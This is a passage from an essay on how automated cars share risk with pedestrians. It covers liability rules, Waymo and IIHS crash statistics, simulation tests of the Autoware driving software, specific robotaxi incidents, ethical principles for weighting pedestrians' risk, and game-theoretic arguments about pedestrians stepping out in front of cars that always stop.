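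Under strict liability, the maker would pay even without proof of carelessness. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) argues that this rule might suit a driverless world because it would hold makers accountable for crashes. The association represents trial lawyers, whose clients would benefit, but the economic argument doesn't depend on its source. A maker that pays for all the harm its cars do has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no court has thought of.

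That works only if the maker pays for all the harm. German vehicle keepers are strictly liable but can still deduct the pedestrian's share of the fault. In Texas, the woman would recover nothing under a strict-liability statute that left the 51% bar in place. To make companies count her whole loss, a legislature would also have to restrict the defence that the pedestrian was at fault, as France has done.

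Companies could object that this would favour human drivers, who would go on paying for only part of the harm they do. If the extra cost kept automated cars off the road, pedestrians might end up worse off. Going by Waymo's own figures, the cost seems manageable. The company reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. If those crashes are equally severe, its cars do $7 of harm to pedestrians for every $100 that human drivers do. Paying for all of it would cost Waymo $7, far less than the $40 that human drivers would pay if they covered 40% of the harm they do.

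## How automated cars have behaved around pedestrians

Waymo's figure of 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes is the best-known evidence against the third premise, that giving drivers priority puts more risk on pedestrians than a feasible alternative would. But the figure is based on very few crashes, and it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under a different right-of-way rule.

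### Seven crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, however slightly, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. That is about one crash every 39 million miles for Waymo, compared with an estimated one every 3 million for human drivers.

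Seven crashes are too few to give a precise estimate. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of seven is consistent with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 at the 95% confidence level, so the true reduction could be from 84% to 97%. Even an 84% reduction would be very large, and an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo had already found a statistically significant fall in pedestrian crashes after 56.7 million miles.

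The 93 crashes are an estimate, so they need more scrutiny than the 7. Waymo's researchers start with state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars use, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. The resulting human crash rate varies greatly by location. For injury crashes of all kinds, it is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

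The researchers also raise the human count because a federal agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human count would be about 63 pedestrian crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 89%. The estimate is national and covers all injury crashes, so it may be wrong for pedestrian crashes in these cities. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

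Robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Critics of robotaxi statistics often point this out, but it doesn't affect counts of injured pedestrians, who are outside the car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on automated cars with police reports on human drivers and found that a smaller share of the automated cars' crashes injured somebody. Empty cars explained about 42% of that gap.

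Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, checked Waymo's overall record from 2021 to 2024 by a different method. They read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes in about 50 million miles met that standard. Smart Cities Dive puts Waymo's rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the 82% Waymo reports. The study still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no law requires companies to publish their mileage.

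Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where people walk much more. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. Another possible reason is that the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area, which would bias the comparison against Waymo if its cars spend more of their time in the crowded centre. Waymo's own figures, which adjust for location, show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

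These findings don't show how automated cars affect pedestrian deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistical test. American drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024 and cover about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, they would kill 0.6 pedestrians in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be very weak evidence. Injuries on city streets are also a poor guide to the 45 mph arterials where so many pedestrians die. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped.

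Streetsblog USA called the human-driver benchmark "way too low" in a headline. In other research, Waymo uses a stricter benchmark, a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo says it can't turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

### Crosswalks and everywhere else

To test the third premise against the road record, we would at least want to know where the injured pedestrians were crossing. Waymo's published results don't include this. They divide crashes into eleven types, one of which covers all pedestrian crashes. The IIHS study also treats pedestrian crashes as a single type.

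Waymo publishes the federal report number for each crash it counts, so a researcher could look up all seven pedestrian crashes and begin to separate those at crosswalks from those elsewhere. But seven crashes are too few to show a difference between the two kinds of crossing. To use invented figures, if 60% of human drivers' pedestrian crashes happened at crosswalks and two of Waymo's seven did, the difference could still be due to chance.

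| | At crosswalks | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, expected | 56 | 37 |
| Waymo | 2 | 5 |
| Reduction | 96% | 87% |
| 95% confidence interval | 87% to over 99% | 69% to 96% |

The cars seem to protect people better at crosswalks, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

The reports are another difficulty because a company employee writes the account of each crash, much as a driver's version often shapes the police form when a pedestrian has died. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these accounts and compared the results with separate data on which part of each vehicle was hit. The contact data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. A researcher who relied on the same accounts to decide whether a pedestrian was in a crosswalk might make similar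 mistakes.

Yielding might cause other kinds of crash. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and the driver behind runs into it, Teoh and colleagues count a pedestrian crash only if somebody on foot was also hit. So far, the caution of Waymo's cars does not seem to have led to many rear-end crashes. Other drivers rear-end them 40% less often than they rear-end human drivers. That is mildly encouraging for a rule that would make cars slow more often, although cars that braked for everyone at the kerb might lose this advantage.

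Even if all seven injured people had been crossing mid-block, Waymo's cars would still have greatly lowered the risk for pedestrians as a whole. A rule that made the cars slow for people at the kerb might still have prevented some of their injuries.

### The same software in both places

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran simulations to test Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. They tested it in 14 kinds of traffic situation, including a pedestrian crossing at a crosswalk and a pedestrian crossing away from one. They ran each test case three times. The software failed any situation in which it had a collision, and it passed 6 of the 14.

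| | At a crosswalk | Away from a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 150 | 99 |
| Collisions | 0 | 78 |
| Runs in which the car let the pedestrian go first | 150 | 6 |
| Delay before braking, where the car braked | 0.6 to 1.5 seconds | 1.0 to 3.1 seconds |

In the other 15 runs held away from a crosswalk, the car avoided a collision only because it passed before the pedestrian reached its path.

The car was travelling at only 5 metres per second (11 miles per hour), and the researchers excluded cases where braking could not have prevented a collision. They also gave the software the exact position of everyone nearby, so failure to detect the pedestrian can't explain the collisions. In the 27 easiest runs, the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice, but it hit the pedestrian in 21 of them. In at least one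 collision, the pedestrian stepped out when the car was almost 24 metres, or nearly five seconds, away.

The two tests differed in how the simulated pedestrian moved, as well as in whether there was a crosswalk. Away from the crosswalk, the pedestrian walked along the roadside and then suddenly turned to cross, which is harder to predict. But the delay was measured from when the pedestrian began to cross, so the sudden turn doesn't explain why the car took up to three seconds to brake. Liu and colleagues tested the software from the outside and do not identify the cause. The software may have a fault like the one in Uber's test car, whose software did not account for people crossing except near a crosswalk.

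These results show that driving software can protect people almost perfectly at crosswalks and very badly elsewhere, but they don't show that any robotaxi does so. In the same study, Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, so no company could put it on the road in that state. Liu and colleagues also ran a small closed-track test with a real Tesla using its driver-assistance system, which needs a human supervisor. A child-sized dummy crossed in front of the car five times, away from a crosswalk, and the car avoided it every time.

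Autoware also relied too heavily on its right of way over other cars. When it had priority in a roundabout and another driver was clearly forcing their way in, it didn't slow down until the other vehicle was in its path, and several crashes followed. Liu and colleagues call this understandable but want the software to be more careful when someone shows no intention of stopping. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian who is supposed to wait.

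Autoware's caution at crosswalks caused long waits. In 99 of the 150 runs, it either waited at least five seconds after the pedestrian had left its path or had still not moved on when the test ended. It would be hard to argue that a pedestrian-priority rule is feasible if it produced such long waits along a whole shopping street. But the car was waiting after the pedestrian was already safe, so engineers could shorten the wait without making the car brake any later.

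### Yielding on real streets

Evidence about how robotaxis yield on public streets is much less systematic. In December 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo cars repeatedly driving past him while he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. His test at one crosswalk can't show how often the cars fail to yield, and Waymo has since revised its software. The cars may also have broken no rule when he was still on the kerb, because the model code requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in the crosswalk.

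The test raises doubt about an assumption behind the case against drivers' priority, that cars slow for someone waiting at a crosswalk but not for someone waiting mid-block. If cars pass both, applying the crosswalk rule mid-block would help pedestrians little. A useful reform would have to require cars to slow before anyone steps out.

Waymo has made its cars more assertive. Managers told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that the change was deliberate, because cars that were too passive disrupted traffic. A decisive car can be easier for other road users to predict, but it may also leave fewer gaps for people to cross. About four fifths of the miles behind the 93% figure date from after January 2025, so any resulting increase in pedestrian injuries has so far been too small to noticeably worsen that figure. Injury counts do not measure whether people now wait longer at the kerb.

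Around school buses, the law gives people on foot priority even away from a crosswalk. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading so that children can cross safely. Blad (2026), in Education Week, reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 incidents in one school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped buses, some while students were getting on or off. Waymo announced a recall of the software in December 2025, but on January 12, 2026, another of its cars passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

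The rule on stopping for school buses is about as clear as a traffic rule can be, because flashing lights and an extended stop sign show where it applies. Waymo's cars still didn't follow it reliably after the company tried to fix the problem. A city that gave pedestrians priority mid-block would face a harder problem, because no lights or sign would show that someone meant to cross. The city would need to test the cars' behaviour as well as change the law.

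### What priority contributed in four incidents

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the GHSA, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". That is the right way to judge how safe the cars are overall, but a single incident can help show whether a different right-of-way rule would have changed what happened.

In August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father. According to his account in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move as she stumbled, so he rushed forward with her stroller to block it, and the car stopped about 13 feet away. Waymo said that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had already stopped before he moved the stroller. Maxwell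 reports complaints to the company, the police and the city, but no finding by a regulator.

Neither side disputes that the girl had priority. They disagree about the order of events over a few seconds, which the car's recordings could probably settle. Even on Waymo's account, the car did not make its intention clear enough for the father to trust it to yield to his daughter. He saw its signal that it would yield, but did not wait to see whether it would stop. Because nobody was hurt, the incident won't appear in the injury figures.

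In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging likely injured her further.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. State regulators said the company had not shown them the part of the video with the dragging, and Cruise at first denied withholding it. In 2024, the company admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash.

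The woman was crossing against a red signal and did not have priority. More caution by the Cruise car might have helped before the first impact, and Philip Koopman has criticised it for accelerating while she was still in the crosswalk ahead. But the car dragged her because its software failed to recognise that a person was underneath. Right-of-way rules do not address that failure, and the state acted on the danger and the missing information, regardless of who should have yielded.

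Late on a Friday night in August 2026, a car struck a man on Maple Avenue in Dallas and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). He died. If right of way played a part, it was between him and the first driver, because he had no choice about yielding to the Waymo car once the collision threw him into its lane. The death is outside Waymo's published comparison, which ends in June and doesn't include Dallas. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, so this one would have been included if it had happened earlier and in one of the five areas the comparison covers.

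In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica at about 8:30 on a Friday morning. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Its summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes her as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on video that emerged later. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap in front of it. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour. It braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

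KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's claim that the car had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour by the time it hit the child. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo also said its own model showed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. That is plausible, since software can start braking sooner than a person can.

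Police said the girl had entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Under California law she had to yield to a car that close. Her failure to yield seems not to have changed how the car treated her, since it braked once she was visible. Giving visible pedestrians priority mid-block would not have helped her, because she was hidden until the last moment.

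The main question was how fast the car should pass a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at drop-off time to take due care towards people its sensors couldn't yet see. NHTSA investigated this question, asking whether the car had used "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The NTSB's preliminary findings of March 2026 did not name a probable cause.

Waymo's figures allow a rough answer. A car that brakes steadily loses the same amount of squared speed over the same distance, whatever speed it started from. If braking took this car from 17 miles per hour to 6, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it completely from any speed up to

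√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 miles per hour

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before it. Even if Waymo is right that a human driver would have hit the girl much harder, its car would probably not have hit her if it had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet.

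## How the risk of crossing should be shared

Staying at 15 miles per hour for another 40 feet would have delayed the Waymo car in Santa Monica by about a fifth of a second. The girl it hit did not have the right of way. Whether a car should accept a delay for someone in her position is a moral question, and people usually answer it with one of four principles. They say the car should follow the law, minimise total harm, protect the people who pose the least danger, or give less weight to people who knowingly break rules.

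### Following the law

Two people whose paths cross need to know who will wait, and almost any rule will do if both know it. The present rule is public, courts can apply it, and elected legislatures can change it. Engineers at a private company have no such authority, so on this view they should apply the rule and leave reform to others. Motordom helped write the rule, but that doesn't defeat the argument, because a rule with bad origins can still settle who goes first.

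The law leaves too much unsettled about how to share the risk of crossing. The woman at the kerb must wait, but the car doesn't have to pass her at 30 miles per hour. It also has a duty of due care, and no statute requires it to use its priority. A car can be within the law at either 20 or 30, although in the earlier example only the slower car stops in time.

Specialists don't treat legality as decisive either. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the oncoming lane is empty, and the passenger will reach an important meeting on time if the car keeps its speed. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. If a car may sometimes break a rule to pass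 a cyclist, it can surely give up its right of way to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

### Minimising total harm

Under this principle, every injury counts equally, whoever suffers it, and the best rule is the one with the lowest expected total. Whether that rule favours cars or pedestrians depends on the injury figures.

Suppose cars pass people at the kerb of a busy road 10 million times a year, and slowing delays each car's single occupant by two seconds. The delays add up to about 5,600 hours a year, worth about $111,000 at $20 an hour. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if it prevents at least one death every 117 years, even if it prevents no other injuries.

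Many people will object to adding up small delays, because nobody notices two lost seconds, yet the total can outweigh a life. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

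Unlike Jones, who is certainly in pain, the woman faces only a tiny risk. Everyone who drives accepts, for convenience, a tiny risk of killing somebody. But this defence of imposing risk works best when the people who benefit from the risk also bear it, and many pedestrians don't own a car.

### Protecting people who bring little danger

A two-tonne car at 30 miles per hour has about 2,600 times the kinetic energy of an adult walking. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people deserve compensation when they are hurt by a risk much greater than any they impose in return. The same idea supports making the car do more than the pedestrian to avoid a crash, as Britain's hierarchy of road users does.

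An expert group appointed by the European Commission took a similar view in its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. It recommended that these cars put no category of road user at more risk than conventional driving does. It also said that the cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else, and that the cars should adapt to vulnerable people rather than the other way around.

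For unavoidable crashes, the group preferred principles for distributing risk over a script that specifies whom to hit. Suryana and colleagues object that this offers little guidance for everyday driving, where a crash is usually avoidable. The recommendation to adapt to vulnerable people does apply at the kerb, but it doesn't specify how much a car should slow down.

One problem with this principle is that vulnerable people aren't always on foot. If a driverless bus brakes hard for a healthy adult who steps out, a frail passenger standing in the aisle may break a hip, and a motorcyclist behind the bus could die. The principle also has no obvious stopping point. Taken to its limit, it would require cars to pass every parked van at 5 miles per hour, the speed Brad Templeton rejected.

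### Discounting people who break the rules

The case for giving rule-breakers less weight starts with their responsibility for the risk they take. An adult who has a safe, legal way to cross and knowingly takes a risk instead has a weaker claim on other people's time than someone with no choice. People who wait for the signal when they walk might also resent being delayed as passengers by those who don't.

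The Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that many people share this intuition. Participants decided whom a car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, covering almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants tended to spare pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing against the signal. Of the nine preferences the survey measured, this was the fourth strongest, behind sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

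But the fact that people have a preference does not justify it. The same participants tended to spare executives over homeless people and fit people over overweight ones, and no maker could defend building those preferences into a car. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more tolerant of illegal crossing. If people's views depend on how strictly their country enforces its rules, the survey is partly measuring the custom whose fairness is in dispute.

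The deaths in the survey were also certain, whereas the choice for a car passing a kerb is between a small risk and a short delay. A legislature that punishes jaywalking with a modest fine hasn't authorised anyone to treat the offender's life as worth less. A defender of doing so could answer that this isn't punishment, only a refusal to protect her from her own choice. That answer holds only if she knew the rule and had a reasonable alternative.

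### The principles in code

A planner can apply these principles by weighting the risks it estimates. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published a planner of this kind in 2023, designed to follow the European expert group's recommendations. For each path the car might take, it estimates each person's risk as the chance of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then scores the path on the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, how equally the risks are shared, and who is responsible for them. It also sets a maximum acceptable risk.

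An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the weights. A car with one passenger approaches the woman at the kerb, with a motorcyclist close behind it.

| Serious injuries per 100 million encounters | Car keeps its speed | Car slows | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at the kerb | 8 | 4 | |
| Passenger | 0 | 1 | |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 5 | |
| Total | 9 | 10 | Keep speed |
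| Risk to the worst-off person | 8 | 5 | Slow |
| Total if the woman's risk counts double | 17 | 14 | Slow |
| Total if the woman's risk counts half | 5 | 8 | Keep speed |

Both choices are legal, so the law doesn't settle which is better. Slowing gives the lower total risk once the woman's risk counts for more than 1.25 times anyone else's. The figures for the danger from behind are probably too high, since other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars less often than they rear-end human drivers. If slowing raised the motorcyclist's risk only from 1 to 2, it would give the lower total even with everyone's risk counted equally.

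In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating risk only from the car's perspective. The risk can look different to someone else in the same encounter, because a driver with the automated car in a blind spot is less sure where it will go, and a crash may injure one side far more than the other.

Their own planner estimates the risk to the automated car and the risk to everyone it might hit. An "egoistic" setting minimises the former, an "altruistic" setting minimises the latter, and a "collective" setting minimises the average:

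collective risk = (risk to the car + risk to others) / 2

In every setting, the planner also tries to follow its route at a target speed. The researchers simulated 683 scenarios of merging, T-junctions and highway traffic. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other settings, varying how well other road users could predict the car.

The collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. In the 547 T-junction scenarios, the car travelled only about 1% less far. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

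At least among vehicles, a car can make others considerably safer while giving up little of its own safety. The scenarios had no pedestrians, and the other road users didn't react to the car. With a pedestrian, the risk to the car's occupants and the risk to others would differ much more, because a collision that kills her may only dent the car. A planner that counted only the risk to the occupants would have almost no reason to slow for her.

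The planner drives more assertively when it estimates that others can predict its movements. This makes sense for merging traffic, but it could work against pedestrians. A pedestrian who has learned that cars never stop mid-block can predict them very well, so the planner might keep its speed because she expects it to, and reinforce the custom of not stopping.

### A child, a drunk adult and a half-mile walk

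Three people might be standing at the kerb mid-block: a child, a drunk adult, and a sober adult whose nearest crosswalk is half a mile away.

| | Child | Drunk adult | Adult far from a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the law | Car goes first, with special precautions | Car goes first, with special precautions | Car goes first, with due care |
| Minimise total harm | Slow | Slow | Slow if enough people cross there |
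| Protect those who bring least danger | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Give less weight to knowing rule-breakers | Full weight | Disputed | Nearly full weight |

A child is the easiest case because she can't knowingly accept a risk she doesn't understand, so her decision to cross is no reason to give her safety less weight. The model code already requires drivers to take proper precautions when they see a child, so even people who want cars to follow the law have little reason to support passing her at full speed.

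The drunk adult chose to drink but may not have chosen to step into traffic, and by walking home he put other people in less danger than if he had driven. Even if his drinking justifies giving his injury less weight, that has to be balanced against the greater chance that he will step out. If he is ten times as likely to do so as a sober adult, the case for slowing down is ten times as strong, or five times as strong if his injury counts half as much.

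If the third person's destination is directly across the road, using the crosswalk means walking a mile, which takes about 19 minutes. On many blocks she may legally cross where she is, as long as she yields. She knows the risk, but the detour is so long that it would be unfair to hold her choice against her. If few people cross there, slowing every car may be an inefficient way to protect her, and the city could do better by adding a crossing.

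The case for giving a pedestrian less protection is strongest for a sober adult who steps out beside a crosswalk to save a few seconds, but the software would have to distinguish her from everyone else. A camera can't detect whether someone knows the law, and it may confuse a drunk person's walk with a disabled person's. People wrongly placed in her category would also get less protection. A court can at least hear her explanation before it reduces her damages, whereas a car would reduce her protection without hearing it.

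Priority can therefore tell people who should wait, but it doesn't justify counting a pedestrian's injury as less serious.

### If cars always stop

A more practical defence of drivers' priority is that people who know cars will always stop may step out whenever they like and bring traffic to a standstill. This argument doesn't depend on treating anyone's injury as less important.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is never drunk or distracted, so people can step out in front of it with confidence as long as it has room to brake.

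The blog post *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019) gives a version of the game with illustrative payoffs, with the pedestrian's listed first in each cell.

| | Car goes | Car stays |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian stays | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice. Either the car goes and the pedestrian stays, or the pedestrian goes and the car stays. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Road rules and customs decide which one people expect at a given place. If the pedestrian knows that the car will stay whenever someone steps out, only the right-hand column matters to her. She gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so she goes every time.

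That conclusion needs her to be almost certain. Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that the car will keep going. She does better by stepping out if

3(1 − p) − 5p > p

which is true when p is below one third. But −5 is a very mild payoff for being run over. If it were −1,000,000, she should step out only if p were below about 3 in a million. A car that nearly always stops would not give her that much confidence, especially if she couldn't tell it from the human-driven cars around it.

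The game also shows that legal priority does little to keep people on the kerb. If a car will brake for anyone in the road, a pedestrian has the same opportunity to cross whether or not the car has priority. She is deterred by the possibility that it can't stop in time, which depends on its speed. So in practice, the argument is a defence of approaching people too fast to stop for them.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the three futures Millard-Ball considers possible. In the first, "pedestrian supremacy", people cross city streets as they please, cars drop passengers at the edge of the centre, and walking becomes faster than driving. In the second, governments respond with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for crashes. In the third, people keep driving themselves because automated cars are too slow. Millard-Ball sees at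 least one benefit in the first future, telling Maclean's in *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* that parents might let children play in the street again.

The third outcome depends on fear. As Millard-Ball puts it, human drivers "retain the credible threat that they will collide with jaywalking pedestrians".

### How people treat automated cars

The newest evidence comes from *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), an experiment in which Soni and Fox asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small automated vehicle. When a collision was possible, the vehicle's software chose at random between full and half speed, with the odds set by a version of the game of chicken. The vehicle became more likely to yield as it and the pedestrian got closer, but there was always some chance that it wouldn't.

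Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. This figure is a poor measure of how bold people are, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which pushes the results towards an even split. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could stop it. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision would be no worse for them than a three-second delay.

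The three emergency stops may be more informative, because all the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the person with the stop control and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. So a few people took advantage of a guaranteed stop, though in only 3 of about 540 crossings.

Soni and Fox want automated vehicles to credibly threaten pedestrians with either a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of the vehicle coming uncomfortably close. The first option would deliberately endanger people, including children and drunk adults, to save time. The second is less dangerous but would still intimidate people into staying out of the road.

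News reports describe harassment more often than opportunistic crossing. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who stopped a Waymo car that January by walking in front of it, then punched its windows and threatened to kill the three passengers. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a car and asked the passenger for her number. Giving the car priority would not have helped in either case, because no acceptable rule would let it drive into people to get away.

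Drivers exploit the cars too. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said the car didn't dare compete for lanes, so other drivers cut in front of it.

Studies of how people cross in front of automated cars disagree. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. The 60 participants in a French virtual-reality test hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. But they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car in the near lane gave way while a human-driven one was approaching in the far lane. An automated car that gives way can therefore lead people to step in front of another car that is not stopping.

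Older evidence from the street suggests that deliberate obstruction is uncommon. Researchers disguised drivers as car seats so that ordinary cars appeared to be driving themselves. In five studies over four years in three countries, they recorded ten cases of people trying to annoy or delay the car. But Gizmodo quotes Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's test car programme, as saying "We've seen people bully these cars", even though there were human operators inside.

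Pedestrians can't yet be certain that an automated car will stop for them. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen failures to stop in a week at a San Francisco crosswalk, and that Waymo said its software predicts whether a pedestrian will really cross. A pedestrian therefore has to guess what the software has predicted.

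People are also more cooperative than the game assumes. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that drivers and pedestrians don't behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noticed that pedestrians near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, often waved through a driver who had waited patiently for them, though he also feared that people would tease cautious cars by pretending to step off the kerb.

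Researchers could test Millard-Ball's prediction by comparing how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same spots. Waymo's cars already record when people step out in front of them, so the company could publish the rate and show whether it rises as people get used to the cars.

### Changing pedestrians or changing streets

Andrew Ng's 2018 request that pedestrians be lawful and considerate requires almost no effort, and it might discourage adults from blocking cars for fun. It can't do much to protect a small child or a drunk adult, and someone who crosses half a mile from a crosswalk may already be obeying the law. In Brooks's account, pedestrians are considerate to drivers who are considerate to them. They may be less considerate to a car that can't notice or return a wave.

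Fines are another option. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) model a cyclist meeting an automated car at a crosswalk. Under the original rules, the cyclist always rides across because the car always stops. When they add a fine and give the car priority, the cyclist yields.

The fine doesn't produce that result by itself. It reduces the cyclist's payoff for riding in front of a stopped car from 20 to 5, but Michieli and Badia also raise the payoff for yielding from 3 to 15, reasoning that yielding is now the right thing to do. Without that increase, riding across would still be worth slightly more (5 against 3). They also assume that every offender pays, but in 2024 New York police wrote so few jaywalking summonses that the expected fine for any one crossing was close to zero.

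For fines to deter jaywalking, police would need to catch far more people, perhaps with footage from the cars. That would turn robotaxis into a system for watching pedestrians, and the old racial disparities in enforcement could return if officers chose which recordings to pursue.

Fences don't depend on police, but they lengthen the walk for everyone who needs to cross and would put more people in the position of the adult half a mile from a crosswalk. In *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens*, Tranter (2025) worries that Britain could restrict walking this way without passing a jaywalking law. He was responding to a company involved in planned British trials, which had complained that London has "seven times more jaywalkers than San Francisco". Tranter, a former cycling and walking commissioner, wants the technology to adapt to how people already use streets.

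Lower speeds protect people whether or not they follow the rules. Michieli and Badia cite World Health Organization figures that put a pedestrian's risk of death at about 10% at 30 km/h (19 mph) and 50% at 45 km/h (28 mph). Brian Tefft's 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found lower risks that still rose steeply, from 10% at 23 mph to 50% at 42 mph. In Michieli and Badia's simulation, slower cars had more collisions because people crossed more readily, but fewer of those collisions were fatal.

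Slower traffic makes trips longer, but so do frequent stops. If stopping for a pedestrian and getting back up to 30 miles per hour takes a car an extra 10 seconds, six stops in a mile add a minute to a two-minute trip. A car driving at a steady 20 miles per hour would cover the mile in the same three minutes.

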